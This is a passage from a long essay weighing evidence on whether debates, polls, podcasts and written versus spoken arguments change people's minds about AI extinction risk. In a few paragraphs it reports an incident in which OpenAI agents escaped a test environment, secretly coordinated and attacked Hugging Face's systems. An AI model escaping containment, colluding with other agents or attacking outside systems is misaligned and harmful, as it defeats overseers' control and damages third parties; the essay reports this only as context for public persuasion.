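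Commenters on LessWrong pointed out the main weakness, which is that the best-liked text hardly argued for the risk. Steinhardt mainly argued that larger AI systems can behave in qualitatively new ways, and most of the posts in his series had little to do with danger. One commenter noted that an article unrelated to AI risk could have won. The talk by Gates is a partial exception, because it discussed the arguments about risk at length and still came second. However, the researchers had been exchanging emails with Gates, who had not yet paid them. They also saw the authors' names and went through the material in a fixed order, so reputation and fatigue could both have affected the scores. The top two had average liking scores of 5.7 and 5.4, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

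Russell's *Of Myths and Moonshine* ranked fifth of eight in Gates and Burns's study and first of four in Field's. The difference shows how little a place in such a ranking means without knowing what else was ranked. Ranking first in Field's study also doesn't mean that Russell changed his readers' minds.

### Extinction or nearer harms

The best evidence that reading about extinction changes beliefs comes from three preregistered experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) showed different groups five headlines with short lead texts about extinction, present harms such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits. A control group saw no headlines. ChatGPT rewrote real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups' texts would differ in topic but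 not in style.

This design avoided several problems of the before-and-after studies because it had a control group and each person answered only once. The table gives the difference between readers of the extinction headlines and the control group.

| Rating | Scale | First experiment to measure it | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | +0.25 |
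| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the two figures in the top row and the +0.18 below them remain significant after correction for the number of comparisons. The headlines therefore had a small but repeatable effect on how capable people thought AI was of causing existential harm. The size of the effect again depended on the answer scale. In the third experiment, it was about 6% of the range on the five-point scale. On a ten-point version, it was 0.31 points, or about 3% of the range, and no longer significant after correction.

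Hoes and Gilardi mainly wanted to test the claim that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. The larger third experiment did not reproduce the −0.42, which had hinted at such distraction. People rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones whichever headlines they saw. The blog post *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* objected to the dismissive phrase "sci-fi doom" in Hoes's announcement of the paper, but accepted the result and noted that any bias she had would have favored the opposite one. The experiments only cover what individuals say just after reading a few headlines, so a critic could accept all of these numbers and still think that talk of extinction crowds other subjects out of parliaments and newspapers.

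The capability question asked how likely it was that AI would cause or "be capable of causing" the harm. Hoes and Gilardi noted that this mixes likelihood with impact. A reader could come to think AI might be more capable without changing their estimate of the probability of extinction.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested which messages about AI people thought would make them act, for example by signing a petition. In October 2025, 1,063 Americans compared 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person saw four messages at a time, chose the ones most and least likely to make them act, and did this 15 times. Jobs and children did best. Existential risk had the lowest average score and was the worst or second-worst theme for most demographic groups,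 though it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

Forced choices like these only rank messages against each other. The lowest-ranked message might still persuade people if they saw it alone, and someone who fears extinction may find job losses a better reason to write to a politician. Each theme also had only three messages, so a single one could skew the result. One odd line about an AI therapist lowered the average for the mental health theme, which would otherwise have been about zero.

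Trippenbach and colleagues attribute the result to people's tendency to avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle with unfamiliar dangers. They acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that these tendencies apply to AI. They also make the stronger claim that much of the population may be unable to engage with the subject. The headline experiments are some evidence against this, since five headlines were enough to shift the average response. The two findings are compatible if people can believe more strongly in a risk without feeling moved to act.

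### Expert warnings, news stories and a real incident

In the AI Impacts polls, the argument that did worst at raising readers' estimates of extinction risk was one advocates often use, that leading scientists and company heads fear extinction. This is probably because it gave 5% as an example of experts' estimates. Across the polls, people started with an average estimate of 24% and a median of 11%, so the experts' figure was reassuring for many readers. Quoting someone with a much higher estimate, such as Yudkowsky, might have had the opposite effect.

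Who the experts are also matters. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), by the research firm Engagious, describes focus groups in July and August 2026 in which people turned a dial to register their reactions to a script. The first version quoted warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found these fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. The second version replaced them with the story of an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment and hacked other systems, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect".

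That is plausible, since a real event counters the complaint that the danger is only theoretical, and FRI's sceptics had said they would take AI more seriously if it did something dangerous. But Engagious gives no figures for the effect, had no control group and also changed other parts of the script. For example, it added an admission that AI risk sounds like Hollywood, and it replaced a weak claim that AI makes people dumber with one that AI is dehumanising. The optimistic script used for comparison contained many weak arguments, so the groups did not hear a strong opposing case.

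Earlier tests of news items found larger changes than AI Impacts did. According to *AI X-risk in the News*, people's average estimate of the chance of human extinction rose by about 4 to 11 points after one article or video. An article by Yudkowsky in Time produced the largest rise, but another Time article, by Otto Barten and Roman Yampolskiy, was among the two items with the smallest. This casts doubt on the post's conclusion that reputable outlets have more influence, and the content of the articles probably mattered more than the outlet.

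*Paper Summary* describes a study of American and Dutch readers that used a similar measure. Everyone received the intervention and answered questions before and after it. Women and people with a bachelor's degree were more receptive, and the items did not increase support for military involvement in AI development. The demand effect may account for part of the rise in both studies. It probably doesn't account for all of it, because people in the AI Impacts polls could guess the purpose just as easily and their answers moved by only about a point. A full article may have a larger effect than a single argument.

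### What the public already believes

Many people are worried about AI before anyone tries to persuade them. In an October 2025 Yahoo/YouGov survey, 53% of respondents thought it likely that AI would destroy humanity. Trippenbach and colleagues cite polls in which a fairly steady share, about 60%, were concerned about losing control of AI. In a 2026 survey of 1,007 likely American voters, reported in AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority*, 84% agreed that Congress should make sure somebody addresses the risk of losing control of AI, and 86% wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems.

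These figures depend on the wording too. In the same survey, support for oversight of AI ranged from 59% to 78% depending on how the question framed it. The finding that 53% of the public call destruction "likely" is also hard to reconcile with the median of 11% in the AI Impacts polls. The two groups answered at different times, but that probably doesn't explain such a large gap. Many people may use "likely" for anything they can easily imagine, or to express a general dislike of AI.

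If 84% of an audience already agrees with a statement, the speaker defending it can gain at most 16 percentage points, compared with 47 if 53% agree. The underdog effect also works against that speaker, much more strongly at 84% than at 53%. A resolution that nearly everyone accepts therefore makes it harder for an organiser to show that warnings about AI persuade people.

A debate would also raise drawbacks of regulation that people may not consider when they answer a poll. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) presents opponents' argument that premature rules would sacrifice much of AI's benefit and let China get ahead. A few printed counterarguments seem to have swayed respondents in the AI Impacts polls, so some of the 84% might waver if they heard this argument from a good speaker. However, Engagious found that its participants supported six specific policies,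 such as government testing of AI systems, whether or not they worried about catastrophe.

Agreeing with a statement also requires no commitment, and few people treat AI as an urgent problem. When the Seismic Foundation surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries in June 2025, respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. A debate could move AI up that list without changing anyone's answer on the likelihood of extinction. A yes-or-no vote would miss this change, but a question about priorities would be easy to add.

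Some safety groups now think their main problem is that too few people hear the arguments. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that ControlAI, a campaign group, has started paying popular video creators. One paid collaboration on YouTube got 1.6 million views, compared with just over 8,000 for everything on the group's own channel in 2025 and 2026. If one viewer in a thousand changed their mind, that would be 1,600 people, about nine times the whole audience at Harvard. But nobody knows whether the real rate is close to that, and the view count can include people who clicked away after a few seconds.

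## Debate shows and conference experiments, 2023 to 2026

The YouTube show Doom Debates has been devoted to arguing about AI extinction since mid-2024. Its host, Liron Shapira, is a software entrepreneur who puts p(doom) at about 50%. He asks guests why theirs is lower and tries to change their minds. By February 2026 the show had about 150,000 subscribers, and its guests had included Eliezer Yudkowsky, Max Tegmark and the Nobel laureate Michael Levitt. Shapira (2026) said in *Why I Started Doom Debates* that he wanted to warn people about extinction. He also wanted to improve public debate, because prominent people can dismiss the risk on other podcasts without the host challenging them.

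### The Doom Train

Shapira breaks the case for extinction into a series of claims that he calls the Doom Train. A guest who rejects a claim "gets off" at that stop. Early stops concern whether superintelligence will arrive soon and how far it could exceed human intelligence. Later ones concern whether a very intelligent AI would become moral by itself, whether it would seek power, and whether people will manage to align it. The list covers mostly the same issues as the four replies of Cappelen and colleagues, but in smaller steps. Shapira warns that the stops overlap, so multiplying their probabilities gives only a rough answer.

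Shapira estimated in *Rationalist Podcasts Unite!* that more than half of what he says in a debate restates the guest's position or draws out its implications, and that establishing that position can take the whole two hours. Eneasz Brodski, who co-hosted that conversation, found it tiring to go through every point and suggested starting with the one or two that matter most to the guest. Shapira liked the idea.

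Robin Hanson came on the show to reopen his 2008 argument with Yudkowsky, with Shapira taking Yudkowsky's side. Shapira had practised by arguing Hanson's position against another guest. Afterwards, Shapira wrote in *Robin Hanson and Liron Shapira debate AI x-risk* that they had brought out some of their cruxes but by no means all. Hanson's estimate of the risk was still below 1%. Shapira describes Hanson as rejecting the first claim in the argument for AI risk, because he thinks superintelligence may be more than a century away. But Shapira also had the impression that Hanson was only about 50/50 on that claim. If so, this doubt would only halve his estimate. To get below 1%, he must also think there is less than a 2% chance that all the remaining claims hold, so most of his disagreement must be with later claims.

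Shapira says guests almost never change their minds, and in mid-2025 he called a rise of five percentage points his greatest victory. He blamed guests for defending their egos instead of saying what would persuade them. He still considers the episodes worthwhile because they record where each person disagrees.

Shapira has changed his own mind on one point. He used to think AI unemployment was not a problem. After the computer scientist David Duvenaud appeared on the show, Shapira accepted that people might gradually lose their economic power, and with it control of their future, even if no AI suddenly takes over. This change gave him another reason to worry, so it was easier to make in public than a move towards his opponents.

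### How Liam Robins got from 3% to 8%

The guest who rose by five points was evidently Liam Robins, a mathematics student at George Washington University. In *His P(Doom) Doubles At The End*, Shapira took him through eleven stops, which left Robins with an estimate of about 38%. Robins then lowered it for three reasons that had nothing to do with how AI works. Earlier predictions of doom had failed, superforecasters expected people to survive, and insiders at AI companies and intelligence agencies seemed calm. He gave each reason a factor and multiplied:

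38% × 0.75 × 0.2 × 0.6 ≈ 3.4%

By the end of the conversation he had weakened all three factors:

38% × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.7 ≈ 8.5%

The whole rise came from Robins giving less weight to these three reasons, and his estimate from the stops stayed at 38%. At the stop about morality, he gave a 30% chance that intelligence makes an AI good. He said Shapira could plausibly argue him down to 15% or 20%, but he wanted to hear from someone who believed this before he moved. He moved more readily when Shapira read out former US security officials' endorsements of Soares and Yudkowsky's book. These endorsements are poor evidence of what officials think, since publishers print only favourable ones, and one of the officials wrote that readers need not agree with the book's predictions.

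Robins called his factors Bayes factors, which should multiply the odds, not the probability. Multiplying the odds would have taken him from about 5% to 12%. Shapira exaggerated the change too, comparing it to a jump from 50% to more than 90%. In terms of odds, a rise from 3% to 8% is equivalent to one from 50% to about 74%. Robins said his gut feeling was still about 5% and agreed that he saw the whole thing almost as a theoretical exercise.

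Robins had also changed his mind through reading three weeks earlier, when an Anthropic paper on misaligned AI agents led him to lower his probability that AI will be aligned by default from 40% to 15%. That raised his probability of an attempted AI takeover from 50% to 75%, which raises his final estimate by half. His conversation with Shapira multiplied that estimate by about 2.5. This comparison can't settle which medium persuades better, because it covers only one person and because the paper offered new experiments while Shapira mostly offered arguments.

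Cases like this are weak evidence that live debate changes minds. Shapira chooses the guests and decides which changes to celebrate. Robins gave his new number to a host who openly hoped for a higher one, and an answer at the end of a recording doesn't show whether the change lasted. He was also a student who hadn't built a career on a low estimate, unlike Hanson, who has defended his position since 2008. Shapira's statement that guests rarely move is more credible, because he would much rather report the opposite. But it covers only what people admit during the recording. Brodski recalled that he took months to give up his belief in God and never changed his mind within a single conversation.

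### Flags at LessOnline

At LessOnline, the Berkeley conference where he faced a series of challengers in June 2026, Shapira defended each of these claims for 15 minutes:

- Godlike superintelligence is coming soon.
- People won't align the first superintelligences.
- Even with aligned superintelligence, the result will be lethal.

A challenger could keep going until half the audience raised flags. Challengers took ten turns in under 40 minutes, or about four minutes each.

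The first claim produced little disagreement once Shapira explained it. One challenger didn't expect superintelligence until 2032, but Shapira counted that as soon. He later said that even 2050 would be pretty soon.

On the second claim, a challenger called Ishan objected that an AI system starts its training with no goals, so training can't be hiding an original wish to kill people. Shapira compared superintelligent machines to biological life, which was bound to spread once it appeared. Ishan replied that we have evidence for life and asked for evidence about AI. Shapira had just begun to answer when the flags went up and the next challenger took over.

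The rotation worked better on the third claim. Shapira expected many owners of superintelligent AI to end up in something like an unstable nuclear arms race. William, another challenger, replied that the first aligned superintelligence might have a month's lead, which it could use to stop rivals from appearing. Shapira said this rejected the premise that there would be many owners. Ishan returned and doubted that a world with many owners could arise. Marius then complained that Shapira had not answered William, and said that someone defending a three-step argument shouldn't make extra assumptions that make it easier to defend. When Marius asked whether a single winner was more likely, Shapira said he hadn't thought about it and could go either way.

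That was a substantial concession. Suppose there is a 40% chance that people align the first superintelligences, and a 60% chance that a conflict among many owners would then kill everyone. If there are sure to be many owners, the third claim adds 24 percentage points to p(doom). If a single, peaceful winner is just as likely, it adds only 12. A lone opponent might have dropped the point after Shapira's first reply, but here new people kept returning to it.

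The flags don't show who persuaded the audience. People may have raised them out of boredom, or because they disliked Shapira's answers, as he pointed out.

### Prominent opponents

Shapira would like to debate Sam Altman and Marc Andreessen, and has invited Altman and Dario Amodei on Twitter but received no reply. Conjecture similarly wanted a broader conversation when it made its standing offer of live debate, as AI risk was reaching the mainstream. Its earlier discussions were technical and involved people who already worked on alignment. One was between Paul Christiano and a member of Conjecture's staff, and another was between Rohin Shah and Connor Leahy, the company's chief executive. As an example of the broader conversation it wanted, Conjecture cited a debate between Leahy and Joseph Jacks, an investor in open-source software, about whether human-level AI is an existential risk.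 It is unclear how many debates the offer produced.

Famous opponents attract more listeners but have more to lose by conceding a point. Conjecture's preference for opponents with a large following may therefore have made it less likely that anyone would change their mind on stage, even if it increased the number of listeners who might.

On 17 September 2026, Steven Bartlett released a debate of more than two hours on his podcast, The Diary of a CEO, about whether AI could wipe out humanity. Infobae, an Argentine news site, reported that it drew 1.6 million YouTube views in less than a day. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic prompted the debate. Coxon had written that people building AI seriously believe it could kill everyone before the end of the decade. Bartlett asked each guest for an envelope containing the guest's own estimate of the probability of extinction.

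| Guest | Estimate in the envelope | Later estimate | What he wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy, computer scientist | Guaranteed, if someone builds general superintelligence | None reported | A ban on general superintelligence, but not on AI built for single tasks |
| Nate Soares, president of MIRI | Much more than 10% | None reported | A global treaty to monitor large training runs |
| Ed Zitron, technology critic | 0 | 1% | Less computing power for AI companies |
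| Andrew McAfee, MIT researcher | About 0, a "rounding error" | Unchanged | No regulation until AI does physical harm that nobody can stop |

Infobae reported only one change, Zitron's move from 0 to 1%. He had written zero because he didn't think language models would lead to superintelligence. His 1% was for human error with chaotic software connected to critical infrastructure, and he ruled out machines with a will of their own. He seems to have added another way for people to die, without accepting anything Yampolskiy or Soares had said about superintelligence. His first answer can't have been a literal zero, because no amount of evidence should move someone who considers an event impossible.

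McAfee conceded more, but his estimate did not move. He said that OpenAI had done a terrible job of containing its AI agents during a security test in July, and that people, himself included, had underestimated AI progress for years. He argued that slowing AI down leads to deaths, since self-driving cars could prevent at least 90% of 40,000 road deaths a year. This is a reason to keep developing AI, but it has no bearing on how likely extinction is. He said he would call for regulation if an AI seized Waymo's driverless taxis in San Francisco and ran people over, and nobody could switch it off for a week or a month. That is a demanding test, but LeCun offered none when his interviewer asked before the Munk Debate.

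The guests agreed more about the companies than about extinction. All four accepted that about 1,200 OpenAI agents had secretly coordinated during the July test and that roughly 700 of them had attacked Hugging Face. Zitron objected only to blaming "the AI" for what he considered the companies' actions. He told Yampolskiy and Soares that he disagreed with much of what they said but agreed that the companies were reckless. He also said it was time to start arresting people, and Yampolskiy agreed with the general direction. An audience vote on extinction would have put Zitron on McAfee's side, although he was closer to Soares on what to do about the companies.

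### What divides podcast guests

The four guests accepted the same account of the July attack but expected different consequences. Koçak and colleagues found a similar pattern in the Lex Fridman interviews, where people disagreed more about causes and forecasts than about current facts. To check that this wasn't just because guests talk a lot about causes, the researchers compared each premise type's share of the root disagreements with its share of all premises in the same arguments.

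| Type of premise, existential risk | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causes | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Current facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |

The disagreement about extinction was also unusually direct. Koçak and colleagues paired optimistic conclusions with pessimistic ones and found that 82% of the pairs on existential risk contradicted each other, compared with 37% on jobs and 26% on human relationships. An optimist and a pessimist about AI and relationships can differ in outlook without disagreeing about any particular claim.

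Pessimists most often argued that a misaligned superintelligence would pursue goals that don't include people, or that technology would outpace human oversight. Optimists most often argued that nobody has a credible path to superintelligence in the near future, as Zitron did on The Diary of a CEO, or that AI won't have the drives evolution gave us because people design it, as LeCun did in Toronto.

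The researchers' language models sorted the optimistic reasoning into 38 causal mechanisms and the pessimistic reasoning into 32, even though pessimists had reached more of the conclusions. The greater variety of optimistic arguments gives some support to Shapira's remark that his sceptical guests get off at different stops. He told Robins that their disagreement weakens the case for deferring to them, and Robins said he would trust superforecasters less if they had incompatible reasons for optimism.

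That inference needs some care, because a long argument can fail at any of its steps, so people who doubt different steps may all be right. But they can't all be right if their reasons conflict. A listener can't consistently be reassured both because human-level AI is very far off and because engineers will soon build a safe version.

### Changing the rules of debate

Nathan Young, who helped write the arguments for the AI Impacts polls, thinks the format of debates is part of the problem. He explained in *Debate experiments* that debaters have to worry about how they look to the audience, which stops them from admitting that they are wrong. He tried two remedies, protecting the debaters' status and giving the status to somebody else.

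Young tried the first at The Curve, an AI conference, where he moderated more firmly than usual and gave each debater blocks of time to control the discussion. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, debated the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, and Dean Ball debated Gabriel Weil. Young judged the debates "okay but not great", and both took a long time to reach the main disagreement. He remembered Ball and Weil saying they hadn't really understood each other's positions beforehand. They also weren't very interested in being moderated, and Young thought Ball spent too much time on the defensive.

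For the second remedy, Young and a friend ran ten-minute debates at LessOnline in the style of a royal court. A king or queen set the topic, two knights argued about it, and a fool asked questions. Young thought the knights cared much less about their own positions than debaters in other quick formats. This is plausible, but people playing a role may have less at stake, because conceding a point as a knight doesn't require them to give up a view they defend at work.

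Young was happiest with a session in which one respected person asked all the questions. Oliver Habryka, who runs the organisation behind LessOnline, questioned a panel about the future of the Democratic Party while Young kept others from taking up his time. When a panellist invited a question from the audience, Young asked Habryka whether it interested him. Habryka said no, and the question went unanswered. Later the room sat in silence while Habryka thought of another question. Young felt that this gave the discussion structure, because the panel had to answer what somebody actually wanted to know.

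Young concluded that a good investigator matters most, and cited the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who knows AI well enough to press guests on details. But Young judged his own events by how they felt, and reported no measure of what listeners or panellists believed afterwards. His favourite session also wasn't about AI, and was closer to a group interview than a debate. If it worked because nobody had to win, it supports interviews more than debates. A questioner can also steer a discussion towards his own assumptions, which Young considered an advantage because he trusted Habryka's taste.

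Young thinks much depends on the participants. In *Do you want to do a debate on YouTube*, he looked for people who already cared about the truth and were known for being polite. He later worried that a format that needs such carefully chosen people isn't worth much. He also likes Surrounded, the YouTube format that Shapira copied at LessOnline, but complains that its participants often remove good debaters for making arguments they disagree with.

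Readers of the LessWrong version, *Debate experiments at The Curve, LessOnline and Manifest*, disagreed about whether to keep debating. One thought public debates usually harm the search for truth, because arguing makes speakers and listeners look for reasons to keep their existing views. Another replied with the online debater Destiny's argument that people who lose an argument can go back to their favourite commentator for reassurance, but are more affected by seeing that commentator fail to defend something he said. This would only help if the commentator agrees to appear, and Altman and Amodei haven't accepted Shapira's invitations.

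Several suggestions combined writing with speech. Each debater could send the other about 2,000 words explaining their view, then argue the other's side on stage. Or experts could first write a report on everything they agree about, so that the live debate covers only their disagreements. Young himself suggested a short conversation beforehand, which might save 20 minutes on the day. These proposals address the slow start he had noticed at The Curve and use the stage for quick questions instead of long explanations.

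### Kokotajlo and Kapoor, on stage and in print

Kokotajlo and Kapoor later became leading representatives of two opposing views. In April 2025 Kokotajlo and others published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI progress accelerates sharply once AI systems automate AI research. That month Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan published *AI as Normal Technology*, which argued that AI would change the world gradually, as earlier technologies had.

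Young thought Kokotajlo and Kapoor's debate at The Curve was solid but not spectacular. Kokotajlo also debated Narayanan for more than an hour on *LIMITLESS* (2025), from the podcast Bankless, and Kokotajlo's co-author Eli Lifland debated Kapoor. The debates didn't resolve the main disagreement, which AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* calls "paradigmatic". Kokotajlo's side expects AI to start improving itself in a loop within two to ten years, and expects the resulting systems to overturn any calculation about what AI can't do. Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* has one section on why a middle ground is so hard to find and another on how hard it is to understand one worldview while committed to a different one.

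In November 2025 five people from the two camps nevertheless published a joint article, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), which begins by stating both positions. Some of the five expect AI to transform the world radically within a decade, possibly with superintelligence and tiny factories that build things atom by atom. The others expect steady economic growth like that brought by earlier technologies. Since all five signed the article, each side accepted the description of its own view. Agreeing on such descriptions is a good test of whether people understand each other, and Ball and Weil could not do it at the start of their debate.

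According to an AI-generated abstract of Kapoor and colleagues' article, the two camps also agree that nobody has solved alignment and that safety can't rest on training alone. Both want to keep AI from controlling critical systems by itself. They want developers to be open about their work and undergo independent audits, and governments to be able to track what AI companies are doing. They also want AI's benefits to spread through the economy.

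The abstract also says that AI will keep failing at routine real-world tasks until at least 2029, even as its economic impact grows to rival the internet's. This probably omits a qualification, because Kokotajlo's side thinks AI might be superintelligent by then. Both sides could accept that such failures may continue, or that they will continue if progress is slow.

This agreement can't be credited to writing alone. The authors had already debated one another aloud several times, and they may have learned from those debates where they agreed. They also had months to think, and their purpose was to find common ground, whereas debaters on a stage are there to disagree. The article doesn't show that anyone changed their mind either, since the authors may have held these views on policy all along. Writing did let them revise a shared text until everyone could sign it, which would be very difficult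 to do aloud in front of an audience.

The article left open when AI might begin to improve itself and how much that would matter, but its authors could still agree that nobody should let it happen unmonitored. Kokotajlo's side has reason to want monitoring because they expect self-improvement soon. Kapoor and Narayanan have little reason to object, since monitoring would seldom interfere with the gradual progress they expect.

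## Experiments that compare speech with text

Kokotajlo and Kapoor argued aloud before they wrote together, so their joint article can't show what writing added. Psychologists isolate the effect of the medium by having some people hear a message and others read the same message, then comparing their opinions. Most of these experiments used a single speaker and a subject far from AI, so they compare speech with text but don't test debate.

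### Speeches heard and speeches read

The experiments of the 1930s came closest to a live event, because the speaker was often in the room. *An information-processing analysis of the effects of communication modality on opinion change*, Chaiken's 1975 master's thesis, reviews them. In 1934 the psychologist Wilke tested ten-minute speeches on war, birth control, God and the distribution of wealth. Some college students heard the speaker in person, others heard him over a loudspeaker, and a third group read the text. Opinions changed most among students who heard him in person and least among those who read the text, but the differences were too small to be statistically reliable.

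Soon afterwards Knower compared 20-minute speeches on prohibition with 20 minutes of reading. The number of people who clearly changed their view was 15 to 25 percent higher after the live speech, though Chaiken could not tell from Knower's figures whether the difference was due to chance. Reading appeared more persuasive in two other experiments. In 1933 a pamphlet against war did slightly better than a lecture, but the two were worded differently. In 1965 Japanese students who read a speech defending the American position in the Cuban missile crisis moved towards that position, while those who heard a recording did not. When Chaiken compared the two groups directly, the difference could have been due to chance.

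Earlier reviewers agreed that live speech persuades better than recorded speech, and recorded speech better than print. Chaiken thought they had overstated the evidence, and her summaries support this view.

Reading has a clearer advantage for comprehension, especially when the material is hard. In a 1952 experiment by Beighley, skilled speakers helped listeners follow a difficult text, but people who read it still understood more. The psychologist William McGuire suggested that speech could still persuade at least as well because listeners give in more readily to the part they do take in. If he is right, the best medium should depend on how hard the message is to follow.

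### Easy and difficult versions of one speech

Chaiken compared speech with text in an experiment on 252 psychology students, who thought they were evaluating a law school's training programme. A law student argued that a company need not compensate its workers for a Christmas bonus it had failed to pay. Students watched him on video, heard the soundtrack or read a transcript.

The speech came in two versions of about 955 words with the same three arguments. Sentences averaged about 20 words in the easy version and 30 in the difficult one, which also used rarer words, such as "wage accretion" instead of "wage increase". The recordings lasted about seven minutes, and readers had seven minutes with the transcript. Someone who reads 240 words a minute would have finished in four minutes and had three left to reread the hard parts.

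The table shows how far the students' average opinion, on a 15-point scale, differed from that of 47 students who got no speech.

| Medium | Easy version | Difficult version |
|---|---|---|
| Video | 4.78 | 3.02 |
| Audio | 3.75 | 2.32 |
| Text | 2.94 | 4.73 |

Video was the most persuasive format when the speech was easy, and text was the most persuasive when it was difficult. Chance would very rarely produce a reversal this strong (p < 0.001). The evidence for the individual comparisons is weaker because each figure comes from only 42 students. On the difficult version, text was more persuasive than audio, and the difference was significant at the 1% level even on a strict test. Text's lead over video on that version did not pass the test, and neither did video's lead over text on the easy version.

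Comprehension explains part of the pattern. Readers recalled an average of 2.37 of the three arguments, compared with 1.98 for listeners and 1.92 for viewers. Students who remembered more of the speech also tended to agree with it more. Their ratings of how pleasant the experience was predicted agreement about as well as recall did, and those who watched or heard the difficult version found it much less pleasant than the others did. A difficult speech may therefore be less persuasive partly because people find it unpleasant to watch or hear.

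But better comprehension can't explain why readers found the difficult text more persuasive than the easy one, only why they didn't find it less persuasive. Readers of the difficult version tended to consider the law student slightly more expert, so the long words may have impressed them, or this part of the result may be due to chance.

Chaiken also had an actor deliver each version once confidently and once hesitantly. Viewers and listeners noticed the difference, but it did not reliably change their opinions. With 21 students for each combination of medium, version and delivery, she could have missed a moderate effect. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that a confident manner alone persuades an audience.

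Chaiken and Alice Eagly published an experiment with this design in 1976. Stiff and Mongeau use it as their main evidence on message difficulty in their textbook chapter *Characteristics of Persuasive Settings* (2016). They conclude that no medium is more persuasive overall, and that the best choice of medium depends on how difficult the message is and who delivers it.

### What difficulty means for the argument about AI

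The argument for extinction risk is long, and most of its steps are unfamiliar. Someone who misses a step has little reason to accept the conclusion.

Chaiken's figures give a rough idea of how quickly the losses could add up. Her readers recalled 79% of the arguments and her viewers 64%. Suppose a case has five steps, and people remember each one at those rates, independently of the others. The share of people who remember all five is then

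readers: 0.79⁵ ≈ 31%

viewers: 0.64⁵ ≈ 11%

If the share of people who follow each argument is 15 percentage points higher among readers than viewers, nearly three times as many readers as viewers would follow the whole case. This is only an illustration, because people who follow one step are more likely to follow the next, which would narrow the difference, and Chaiken's three arguments did not depend on one another.

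The difficult version in Chaiken's experiment was also hard only because of its wording. A good speaker can replace words like "accretion" with simpler ones, but the argument will still have as many steps. Bengio and Tegmark each had six minutes to open the Toronto debate on AI extinction risk, slightly less time than the law student in Chaiken's experiment had for a dispute over a Christmas bonus.

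Sceptics face this difficulty too. LeCun's reply in Toronto depended on a particular design for AI with built-in objectives and limits, which takes longer to explain than the claim that superhuman AI is far away. If video favours whatever is easiest to follow, Mitchell's arguments had an advantage over those of the other three speakers.

Listeners may not notice what they have missed. Kasper and Morris, in *The Effect of Presentation Media on Recipient Performance in Text-based Information Systems*, gave 24 business lecturers and graduate students messages by email, audio and video with sound. They understood more when they read than when they listened, yet did not find listening harder. A debate audience may therefore vote with confidence after understanding only part of what was said. The sample was small, though, and Chaiken's students did report more trouble with the difficult recordings.

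Two experiments on memory got different results, but neither suggests that seeing a speaker's face helps people remember an argument. Corston and Colman (2008), in *Modality of Communication and Recall of Health-Related Information*, gave 108 students a health warning in identical words. Those who heard or read it remembered more than those who watched a speaker deliver it on screen. In Chaiken's experiment, viewers and listeners remembered about the same amount.

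Education may also affect how well people learn from each medium. Stiff and Mongeau describe a 2009 experiment in which people with no more than a high-school education recalled news better from television, while people with advanced degrees recalled it better from text. Readers of long technical dialogues about AI are probably closer to the highly educated group, so if they learn a lot from text, that is weak evidence that a general audience would.

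*Comparing a Video and Text Version of a Web-Based Computer-Tailored Intervention* describes a Dutch trial of an online obesity-prevention programme for adults with different levels of education. Compared with a control group, the video version reduced both calorie intake and body mass index, while the text version reduced only calorie intake. The researchers concluded that video worked better regardless of education. That conclusion is stronger than this comparison supports, because one version's effect can be statistically significant and the other's narrowly miss significance even when the two effects are similar.

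### When the audience can see the speaker

Video and live speech draw attention to the speaker. This helps speakers whom people like or trust and hurts those they don't. In 1983 Chaiken and Eagly gave students the same message from a likeable or an unlikeable speaker on video, on audiotape or in print. The likeable speaker was more persuasive on video than in print, while the unlikeable speaker was more persuasive in print.

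Later accounts disagree about audio. Skalski and Tamborini (2005), in *Vividness, Social Presence, and Persuasion*, report that audio worked like video, whereas Stiff and Mongeau report that it worked like print. The question matters for podcasts, which many people hear without watching. One experiment supports Skalski and Tamborini's version. In *Effects of Mode of Presentation on the Influence of Source Characteristics*, female students first read something that made the source of a mobile phone advertisement seem likeable or unlikeable, then either heard or read the advertisement. Likeability made more difference to those who heard it.

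An interview can be enough to make a speaker unlikeable. Skalski and Tamborini adapted the 1983 procedure by having students first read an interview with the speaker, a university administrator who had recently moved from another university. In the interview, he either praised or criticized his new university and its students. His speech was about dividing the academic year into trimesters, so the interview had no bearing on whether he was right.

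In a debate about AI, manner could work the same way. One viewer of the Munk Debate blamed Mitchell's dismissiveness for making LeCun look moderate by comparison. If so, her manner would have mattered less in a transcript. A debater with good arguments and an irritating style would also do better in writing. That seems a point in favour of writing, although a speaker's manner is sometimes evidence, since someone who dodges every question in an interview may have no answer.

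The most famous comparison of media in a real debate comes from 1960, when radio listeners reportedly thought Nixon had beaten Kennedy and television viewers thought Kennedy had won. Nobody had randomly assigned people to radio or television, so the two audiences may have differed before the debate. According to *Is bad news on TV tickers good news?*, the political scientist James Druckman later showed that people who watched the debate relied more on the candidates' personal traits than people who listened to it. Relying on personal traits is sensible when choosing a president, but less so when judging whether a machine would resist being switched off, because the answer doesn't depend on which scientist seems more trustworthy.

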